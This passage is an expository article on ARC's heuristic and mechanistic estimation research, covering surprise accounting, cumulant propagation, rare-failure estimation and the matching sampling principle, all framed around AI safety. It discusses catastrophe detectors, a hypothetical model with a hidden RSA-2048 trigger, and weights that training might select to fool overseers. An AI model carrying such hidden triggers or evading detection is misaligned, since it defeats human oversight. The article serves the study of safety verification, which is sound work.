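A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a counterpart for heuristic arguments. Their heuristic estimator would take a quantity Y and a set of arguments Π and return a best guess at Y, written G(Y | Π). It would always return a number, even with no arguments, and would not look for arguments itself.

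*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone calculates a digit, each could be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. The digit for √101 is 5, which changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

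Calculating a term changes the estimate of that term only. A statistician taking a random sample would also use the known digits to guess the unknown ones, but ARC wants estimators that never do that. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of small trained networks, uses the newer term "mechanistic estimate" for an estimate derived from a model's structure in this way. Right answers on a thousand random inputs are strong evidence that a network is usually right, but they don't show what in the network is responsible.

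Taking the midpoint of the best proved bounds is a simpler way to get an estimator, but the resulting estimates can be inconsistent. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The best proved bounds on the product AB are then 0 and 1, so its estimate is ½. The same is true of A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The four estimates add up to 2, but the products must add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the rest are 0.

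### Two neurons that share an input

For a neural network, Y is usually an average over random inputs, such as the network's accuracy. The simplest estimator, mean propagation, computes each neuron's average value from the averages of the neurons that feed into it, treating those neurons as independent.

Take a tiny network with two independent inputs, z₁ and z₂, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron computes s = z₁ + z₂ and another computes t = 1 + z₂. The output is s × t. (Attention layers also multiply activations together.) Mean propagation gives

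- average of s = 0 + 0 = 0,
- average of t = 1 + 0 = 1,
- average of the output = 0 × 1 = 0.

Multiplying out the brackets shows that this is wrong. The output is z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂ + z₂². The first three terms each average 0, but z₂² averages 1, so the true average is 1.

The two neurons share the input z₂, so they tend to be high together. Their covariance measures this tendency, and the exact rule for a product is

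E[st] = E[s] · E[t] + Cov(s, t).

Here s and t share only z₂, so their covariance is the variance of z₂, which is 1. The corrected estimate is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

Covariance propagation tracks how every pair of neurons varies together. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, so Christiano and colleagues also describe a version that needs less computation because it tracks only the pairs named in the arguments and sets all other covariances to zero. In this version, an argument is a list of pairs that somebody thinks matter. Even the full version is approximate in deeper networks, because the covariance between a product and another neuron depends on how three quantities vary together. The method assumes these quantities follow a joint bell curve, and statistics called higher cumulants can correct for departures from it.

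Ignoring shared inputs can cause large errors even in very small systems. For one logic circuit with three inputs, treating all the gates as independent gives a 47% chance that the output is 1, but the true chance is 25%.

### Counting the surprise

A long enough list of correlations can fit anything, so researchers need a way to tell an explanation from a catalogue of coincidences. In June 2024, ARC's Jacob Hilton proposed a measure called surprise accounting:

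total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a correctly guessed coin flip carries one. The surprise of the explanation counts how often something in it worked out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks to someone who knows the explanation. These correspond roughly to a proof's length and tightness, but they share a unit, so one can add them and compare totals.

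Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves each combine the same 8 inputs through three layers of gates, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, but the circuit seems to output TRUE for every input.

With no explanation, this has a total surprise of 256 bits, because the output for each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have been TRUE or FALSE.

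The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Noting this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE output now carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise, or 106.25 bits for all 256 inputs. The total is 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the 8 inputs enter, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, so the two halves start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. In the later layers, either both connections in a pair have a NOT gate or neither does. The correlation is preserved when one of two matching gates is an AND and the other an OR, and disappears when they are the same type. Nobody has noticed a pattern in the types yet, so the estimate treats them as random, and the correlation halves at each layer, to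 −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125.

The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE. If the halves were independent, this would happen 25% of the time, but the correlation reduces it to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 21.875%. The probability of TRUE is therefore 78.125%, which leaves 91.17 bits of surprise over all the inputs. Checking the 15 pairs of connections adds 15 bits and the OR gate adds 1, so the total is 107.17 bits.

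The last pattern is that matching gates always have different types. Checking the 7 pairs takes 7 more bits. The bottom half is then the negation of the top half by De Morgan's laws, under which, for example, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise about the output remains.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
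|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The measure counts the bits that partial explanations save, even though only the complete explanation is a proof. But these savings can mislead a search. The pattern of NOT gates saves only 0.08 bits by itself, so a search that kept only large improvements would discard it and never reach 23 bits.

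Hilton also suggests that the search can stop when an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. He had built this circuit by choosing the top half at random, adding a negated copy and joining the two with an OR, so he knew there was nothing more to find.

Nobody has such an answer key for trained networks. ARC counted the bits needed to explain a network with 10 weights that picks out the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation takes about 40 bits, including 22 to specify that two pairs of coefficients are equal to within one part in 2,048. Training plausibly required about that much selection, so ARC is fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands this network.

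ARC does not fully understand a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It worked out approximately what 5 of the 16 neurons do, and used the idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But this hasn't given ARC an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, because the remaining neurons are more densely connected and the errors in its approximations grow. Language models can easily do the same task, so ARC regards understanding networks like this one as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

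### An estimate for the largest-number task

Networks that find the largest number in a list let us compare heuristic explanations with compact proofs. Gabriel Wu's draft *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), written during a visit to ARC, estimates the accuracy of a network that reads ten different numbers from 1 to 64. Accuracy here means the average probability that the network gives to the right answer.

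For each possible largest number, Wu's method calculates how strongly the network attends to it and to a typical smaller number. The largest number's share of attention depends on the attention weights of all ten numbers.

The method treats these ten weights as independent, although they aren't quite, since no two of the numbers can be the same. It also treats the contributions to each candidate answer's score as independent, then converts the scores into probabilities. To keep the arithmetic manageable, it stores each distribution as ten averages, one for its lowest tenth, one for its second-lowest tenth, and so on.

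The estimate was 99.992% and the measured accuracy was 99.990%. The cubic proof that Gross and colleagues applied to their ten-number networks established an average lower bound of only 91.4%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because their inputs could contain repeated numbers and they counted each answer as either right or wrong. Still, the gap shows how loose a worst-case bound can be. ARC says that Wu's calculation roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates the error terms where the proof bounds them.

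A near-perfect network is an easy test, though, because guessing 100% would have been off by only 0.01 percentage points. Wu therefore repeated the comparison on 100 copies of the network with random noise added to every weight. The estimates were about 2.5 points too high on average. Part of the excess may come from how the method stores distributions, since using more than ten numbers for each one consistently lowered the estimate. Overestimates could lead people to trust a network too much, and the method gives no limit on how large its error could be.

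It also did worse than ordinary testing. Wu measured the true accuracies by running each network on 10,000 random inputs, which gives a typical error of at most half a percentage point. The draft doesn't include a full surprise count, and Wu strongly suspected that the explanation would exceed the permitted number of bits.

### Why ARC gave up on proofs

ARC's case against proofs for large networks rests mainly on the difficulty of proving that structure is absent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu give a more general reason to expect this difficulty. If a complicated function f assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number with no pattern or bias, it is almost certainly true that, however far past 100 one counts, more than 1% of the values so far are 1s. But a proof would have to use some special structure in f, and f has none, so the claim is probably both true and unprovable.

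On this view, mathematicians prove so much because they choose subjects with enough structure for proofs to work. Researchers who want a guarantee about a trained network can't choose its weights to make a proof work.

Treating the molecules of a gas as independent gives a good estimate of how fast the gas spreads through a room. But the estimate would be completely wrong if complex life evolved in the system, so a proof that it is accurate would have to show that this rarely happens.

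Christiano and colleagues present heuristic arguments as a way to avoid the most demanding requirements of interpretability and formal verification. Interpretability usually aims for explanations that people can understand, which may not exist for every model, and formal verification requires certainty. A heuristic argument only has to let a program produce an estimate. ARC describes its goal as "full, algorithmic understanding", in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research pursues.

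None of these reasons to doubt that proofs will scale is a theorem about neural networks. Training can also produce a lot of structure, and developers can train for more of it, as with the weight-sparse models.

### What a proof can do that an estimate cannot

Unlike a proof, which is equally good whoever supplies it, a heuristic estimate depends on who chose the arguments. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 300 unknown values, of which 100 turn out to be +2 and 200 turn out to be −1, so the true total is 0. The estimator is given only the odds for each value, so it counts each unknown value as 0 on average, and its first estimate is 0. Somebody who wants a high estimate can calculate only the values that are +2. Every calculation will be correct, but the estimate will rise to 200 because the estimator still counts the remaining values as 0.

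Letting an opponent reply doesn't fix this. If the opponent calculates 100 of the values that are −1, the estimate drops only to 100, because each reply moves it half as far. It returns to 0 only when someone has calculated the remaining 100 values, which is brute force. Christiano and colleagues give versions of this with infinite sums in which the estimate never settles. They think only badly behaved quantities have this problem, but say that if it were general, it would call the whole project into question.

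This kind of cherry-picking matters for a safety assessment, where a developer who wants to release a model could present only the reassuring arguments.

Presuming independence can also go badly wrong on rare events. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving in a random direction. Treating the balls as independent reduces a problem with 60 variables to one with 4, and correctly predicts that after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either side. But if all 15 start out moving almost parallel to the line between the halves, and are far enough apart, they never collide and none crosses the line. At long times, this coincidence is the main reason the left side remains slightly more likely. The independence estimate omits this case because it assumes that any two balls could collide at any moment.

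The two standards can be combined. An estimator that accepts proofs as arguments could use a proved bound for, say, a single circuit and estimate the effect of everything else. The result would still be an estimate, but adding more arguments would not change the proved part.

### The search for a coherent estimator

Many different programs could turn arguments into numbers, so researchers have looked for rules that a sensible one must satisfy. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), found many heuristic arguments in mathematics but little earlier work on the rules that govern them.

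Christiano, Neyman and Xu listed six requirements for a heuristic estimator. The estimate of a known constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY should be the product of their separate estimates. If one of the arguments proves that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate should not be negative. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all six.

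The cheaper version of covariance propagation fails on proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the arguments say that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the method sets it to zero. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since X and Z are both closely tied to Y. This raises the estimate to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could repair the method for covariances at a moderate cost, but for higher-order statistics they knew of no repair that avoided an exponential amount of computation.

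Their 2024 paper adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If you expect to raise your estimate after hearing the next argument, you should raise it now. Probability theory has a law of iterated expectations to this effect, and the corresponding rule for an estimator is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is part of the set of arguments Π. In the square-root example, an estimator that knows only the digit for √101 gives 90.5. Asked what it will say once it also knows the digit for √102, it should again give 90.5. The new digit will in fact bring it down to 90, but it had no way to foresee that. A stronger rule, called error orthogonality, says that the estimator's other estimates should not help it predict the error either.

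Christiano and colleagues found these rules attractive but hard to use. A program could satisfy the formula by detecting questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current answer, even if its other estimates were not sensible. The rules also do little to determine the answers to simple questions, since even the simplest case contains the estimator's own code.

They therefore tried measuring errors over many similar problems instead. Suppose the task is to estimate 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are random numbers with mean 0. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but anyone who looks at c₁ can predict its error, which is 2c₁. A good estimator's errors should not correlate with c₁ or with any other simple predictor on an agreed list.

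This approach failed on both problems they studied. The first was estimating the average product of several correlated, normally distributed variables. They showed that even finding a suitable estimator of a simple linear form is computationally intractable in general. The second was estimating the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products of its entries. Ordinary regression gave errors uncorrelated with the predictors, but sometimes produced a negative estimate for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural formula avoided negative estimates, but its errors were predictable. They concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed and left open how to state the principle properly.

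In June 2026, ARC's Michael Winer wrote of the word "mechanistic" that "we don't have a clear definition of it". ARC now focuses less on surprise accounting and more on whether an estimate is more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* presents a method that passes this test on wide networks with random weights.

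## Estimating rare failures without sampling

ARC compares its estimates with random sampling because sampling is the usual way to measure how often a model fails, and it gives no useful answer when failures are too rare to turn up in any test. In 2025 ARC illustrated the problem with a simple training scheme. A developer builds a "catastrophe detector" C, perhaps a team of language models that investigates each output of the main model M and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The developer then looks for a distribution D of inputs that makes catastrophes as likely as possible, while training M to make them as unlikely as possible on D. Both steps depend on

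E[C(M(x))], where x is a random draw from D,

which is the probability of a catastrophe. The detector may be too slow to run on every output once the model is in use, so it has to do its work during training. But with any feasible number of samples, a model that fails once in 10¹⁸ inputs gets the same estimate as a model that never fails, and training has nothing to correct.

Knowing something about the structure of M and C can make rare failures easier to estimate. Suppose C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each of which is true of one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Measuring the three conditions separately, each to within about 10%, takes about 300 million inputs in total, or about 3 billion times fewer.

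The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a shared cause triggers all three on one input in a billion, each condition's own rate rises only from 1,000 to 1,001 in a billion, but the probability of a catastrophe becomes 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Three million samples would almost certainly miss the shared cause, so evidence that no such cause exists has to come from the model's internals.

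### Rare outputs in small language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several ways of estimating small probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). They tested these on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight distributions of random prompts. The rare event was the model giving a particular token the highest score. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4 billion prompts, and they kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a compute budget equivalent to 65,536 runs of the model, in which plain sampling would produce fewer than one case on average.

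One group of methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples from a distribution that makes them more likely, and then corrects for the change in probability. Suppose a model fails on one input in 10 million, and the new distribution makes each failing input 100,000 times as likely. The model will then fail on about 1% of the samples. Weighting each failure by 1/100,000 gives 0.01/100,000, which is the original rate of one in 10 million.

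The other group used activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its activations, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. One version splits the final activations into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then pair each of the 65,536 samples of one part with each of the 65,536 of the other, giving about 4.3 billion combinations.

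Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that fail or nearly fail, which is sometimes infeasible. ARC's example is a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. Finding such an input would require factoring the number, but the check for the factors is somewhere in the model's weights.

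Wu and Hilton also explained that developers with a good estimate of a model's failure probability could train the model to lower that estimate. This is a more general version of adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and trains the model on them. It could work even without an example of the failure. They concluded that reliable worst-case guarantees would require new estimation methods.

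### What counts as mechanistic

ARC wants those methods to be mechanistic, so they must never assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already checked. Let λ(i) be +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number, so λ(12) = −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Winer illustrates the difference by asking for the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

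Suppose we calculate λ for 1,000 of these numbers and the results add up to 40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that +1 and −1 are equally likely and unrelated from one number to the next. It therefore expects the values for the other billion numbers to sum to zero, whatever the first 1,000 results were, and estimates an average of 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The mechanistic estimate is much better here because the true average is very close to zero. Even if the 1,000 numbers were chosen at random, this would not be a sampling method, because it does not extrapolate from them to the rest.

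The same caution can make a mechanistic estimate much worse. For example, if a network outputs 1 on every n-bit input, a sampler that checks 100 inputs correctly estimates that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator given the same 100 outputs, and otherwise only a crude argument that the average is 0, returns 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0. To get the right answer, the estimator needs an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. ARC believes that a short explanation always exists in such cases, though people may not be able to understand it.

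### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, with a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same computation. It concerns a network M with weights θ whose input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. In full, it says that:

- for every network design M, there is an estimator G such that,
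- for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that,
- for every tolerance ε > 0, G is mechanistic, takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, and satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of averaging N = 1/ε² samples, which is Var/N.

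The order of the quantifiers matters. A single estimator must work for every set of weights a design can have. Each set of weights gets its own explanation, which must work for every tolerance.

ARC added the context c to close a loophole. In an earlier version, G estimated only the network's overall average, so π could contain the answer and G could copy it. Now G has to estimate the average over x for a context chosen at random after π is fixed. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ possible contexts, far too many for π to list an answer for each. The principle requires accuracy only on average over c, because a particular c could encode an arbitrary program that π does not explain.

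The conjecture described earlier, in which a procedure builds the explanation during training, is a second version of this principle. Its error bound also averages over the random seed used in training.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that a surprising average must either have a reason or be due to chance, and that a mechanistic estimator can handle both. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple estimate gives 50%. Sampling begins to detect the difference after about 10,000 samples. The difference may arise because different gates share inputs, which an explanation can include.

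Alternatively, the circuit might use only its first 10 bits and happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no reason for the 49%, but an explanation can show which bits matter, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can check those and assume half of the rest output 1. Its squared error would be about a quarter of the error from 512 random samples.

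Because the gain in that example is modest, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates match sampling in general. It expects a method that matches sampling even on patternless problems to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, as in the example of the three conditions. This expectation is a hope about trained networks and does not follow from the principle.

The principle is also a very strong claim. It would imply, for example, that we can estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play.

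### Following a distribution through a network

The clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte, Michael Winer and colleagues at ARC. It covers untrained multilayer perceptrons with L hidden layers of n neurons each. The weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs from one with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average output of one such network over all inputs from its weights.

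The method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. Instead, it follows a summary of the whole distribution of activations from layer to layer. The summary consists of cumulants: the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that describe how three or more activations vary together. The higher-order terms are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The steps are:

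1. Start with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. At each layer of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step is exact if the earlier cumulants are.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with the polynomial that fits it best over the values the neuron usually takes, and use this to estimate the new cumulants.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output, and return its mean.

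Covariance propagation, which came up earlier, is the version that stops at covariances.

The first layer is simple enough to work out by hand. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a neuron that computes a = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and then applies ReLU. The variance of a is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so a follows a standard bell curve. ReLU turns the negative half into zero, which leaves an average of

∫ a · e^(−a²/2)/√(2π) da = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, for a from 0 to ∞.

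The average of ReLU(a)² is half the variance of a, or 0.5, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. The variance after ReLU is therefore 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.

Now add a second neuron that computes b = x₁. It has the same mean and variance, and its covariance with the first neuron before ReLU is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. For two bell curves with variance 1 and covariance ρ, the covariance after ReLU is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …,

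which is 0.150 + 0.029 + 0.001 = 0.180 for ρ = 0.6.

The approximation starts to matter in the next layer. Suppose a neuron there computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. If this value followed a bell curve, its average after another ReLU would be √0.322 × 0.399 ≈ 0.23. The true average is 0.18. ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) doesn't follow a bell curve closely, because it is exactly zero whenever a and b are both negative, which happens 35% of the time. Including the fourth-order cumulant, which reflects this spike at zero, lowers the estimate to 0.21.

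Wide networks are easier because each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, and the distribution of such a sum is usually close to a bell curve. The low-order cumulants then contain most of the information about the distribution. This helps because the number of cumulants grows quickly with their order. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, about 33,000 variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones.

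Stopping at a maximum order K is not quite enough, though. For two different neurons in a layer of this width, ρ is typically around 1/√256 ≈ 0.06, so the second term in the series above is about a fiftieth of the first. But for a neuron paired with itself, ρ is 1 at any width, and the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. ARC therefore uses a separate, more accurate method to calculate cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, it also tracks one extra number that summarises part of the next order. Without these corrections, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

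### How much faster than sampling

Running a network once takes about n² operations per layer. Sampling takes 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of about ε², so its total time is proportional to n²/ε². ARC proved that the basic form of cumulant propagation reaches the same accuracy in the same time, up to a constant factor. A version that stores the higher-order cumulants in a compact, factorised form takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster.

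The proofs assume a fixed number of layers, a polynomial activation in place of ReLU, and an ε that shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n. The faster result also requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². At a width of 256, sampling would need about 65,000 runs to reach that accuracy. The constants can depend heavily on depth, so the theorems guarantee an advantage only when a network is wide enough for its depth. The error is averaged over random weights, so it could be much larger for some networks.

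The researchers then tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. For networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same error. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

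The advantage is larger for rare events. In this test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if the neuron's value is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability p. They allowed enough computation for N = 5,695 samples. Sampling has a mean squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero has a squared error of p², so sampling is worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N.

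Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about two in a million. It beat every other method in the comparison until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. However, an unusually high value in a random network is the kind of rare event that a nearly bell-shaped distribution predicts well. A failure that depends on a specific trigger could be just as rare without detectably changing the low-order cumulants.

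Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can also use them for training. ARC trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running either on sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. A rare and dangerous event may never occur during ordinary training, but training on a mechanistic estimate could reduce its probability without an example of it.

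Depth is the main weakness even for random networks. With 8 hidden layers at width 256, cumulant propagation using cumulants up to fourth order did worse than sampling. ARC conjectures that the error grows roughly as (L/n)^K, so deeper networks would need more width to keep the error from growing. In very narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, despite using fewer arithmetic operations, because nobody has optimised the code.

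### A contest to improve the method

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was confident that others could improve on these methods, and invited them to try in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). The contest started with networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers, a size at which the existing methods begin to perform poorly. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry later gave the depth as 32 layers.

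According to AIcrowd, the platform that hosts the contest, each entry receives a network's weights and must estimate the average activation of every neuron. In the 8-layer example, the computing budget is about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per network, enough to run the network roughly 32,000 times. The score is the mean squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget used. This multiplier is never less than one half, so using less than half the budget does not improve the score further.

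The rules allow any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best methods not to use it. Contestants can use language models as much as they like, partly because ARC wants to see how far AI systems can get on a research problem with a clear score. The second phase offered $80,000 for the lowest errors and $20,000 for the most useful algorithmic idea. AIcrowd scheduled the results for October 1, 2026, and a workshop for mid-December.

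### Other random problems and a failed conjecture

ARC has also matched sampling on problems that don't involve deep networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), Hilton, Robinson and colleagues study averages of products of many random functions. One such average is the probability that a random direction lies within 90 degrees of all k random vectors, which equals the probability that a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. If each vector independently halved the probability, 20 vectors would bring it to about one in a million.

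To account for how the vectors overlap, ARC's algorithm builds up the product one vector at a time. After each step, it replaces the result with the best-fitting polynomial of limited degree to keep the calculation manageable. It then computes the final polynomial's average exactly. Similar methods estimate the permanent of a random matrix and the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

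These successes encouraged ARC to conjecture something stronger, which would also have helped with the lack of a formal definition of "mechanistic". With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit, like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has slightly smaller errors, small enough that their sum is finite. If so, researchers and AI systems might have been able to find mechanistic estimators just by searching for ones with a finite sum, which is a purely mathematical property.

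Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that counts how many values an algorithm looks up. They checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Lean. It means that the main version, about computing time, is very likely false too. They had found estimators with a finite total for several problems, including the random logical formulas, but the counterexample shows that this isn't always possible.

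The result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which is only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. Hilton and colleagues see it as a small setback for the principle and a larger one for the hope of replacing "mechanistic" with a simple formal test. That test would have been imperfect anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo often achieves a finite total but isn't mechanistic. They spent about a person-year on the work and now consider that a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

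### Why trained networks are harder

All these results are for random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network has random weights before training, so a way to update the estimate after each training step would extend the method to trained networks. ARC expects finding such a way to update the estimate to be much more difficult.

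Cumulant propagation works on a wide random network because only the low-order cumulants matter there, but training can make a particular high-order cumulant important. The three neurons described earlier are an example. Together they reveal whether a request is malicious, but any two of them look like independent coin flips, so their covariances are all zero and only a third-order cumulant shows the pattern. If training spread the same information over ten neurons, only a tenth-order cumulant would show it, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten.

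An estimator can't check every cumulant, so it would need an explanation, built up during training, to identify the important ones. The explanation might list the cumulants to track, or it might describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, which would amount to a compressed version of the weights. ARC doesn't think this second approach works quite as stated, because a network could first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the structure that matters would then be in the scrambled result.

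ARC has made the most progress on the networks mentioned earlier that have one very wide hidden layer and in which only the output weights are trained. A polynomial in the inputs can closely approximate such a network's output before the final activation function, and the explanation can contain tables of the polynomial's coefficients. Each cumulant is then an infinite sum of terms, each a product of several of these tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. Otherwise, it has to recognise which terms are too small to matter, and in November 2025 ARC was still working on how to do this.

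Progress is also slow on networks where all the weights are trained, even tiny ones like the 432-weight network that finds the second-largest number. Existing methods are far from working on current language models. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of predicting how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves simple, randomly generated maths problems. Nobody can do this by analysing how the model works, although anyone can measure the rate by running it.

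Language models also have inputs that don't follow a known formula. Researchers can't work out from a model's weights how often people ask it for help with homework, so Winer accepts that they will have to learn about the inputs from samples. He considers this safe because nothing selected the world's data to fool people, whereas training may have selected the model's weights to do so. In a simple case, the inputs might follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. Researchers could estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. By June 2026, ARC had spent very little time on harder cases.

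## How far a heuristic estimate can stand in for a guarantee

Suppose ARC's methods produced an estimate that a model will cause a catastrophe on one input in 10¹⁵. A developer who wanted to rely on that number as if someone had proved it would need four things to be true:

1. If the real failure rate is far from what a simple estimate predicts, there is an explanation for the difference.
2. Finding the explanation takes about as much computation as training the model.
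3. The estimator has not missed an argument that would change the number a lot.
4. The assumed inputs match the ones the model will receive, and the definition of "catastrophe" covers everything it should.

A proof depends only on the fourth.

### Coincidences and reasons

Most mathematicians believe that π is normal, although nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked what justifies such beliefs and proposed the no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, someone should be able to explain why, even without a proof.

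The principle does not cover mild coincidences. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 patterns, and if each pattern has a 1% chance of holding, about ten will hold for no reason.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Such a circuit converts each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits, and no two inputs share an output. Say that a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, such that

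- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation whose length is also limited by a fixed power of the circuit's size, and
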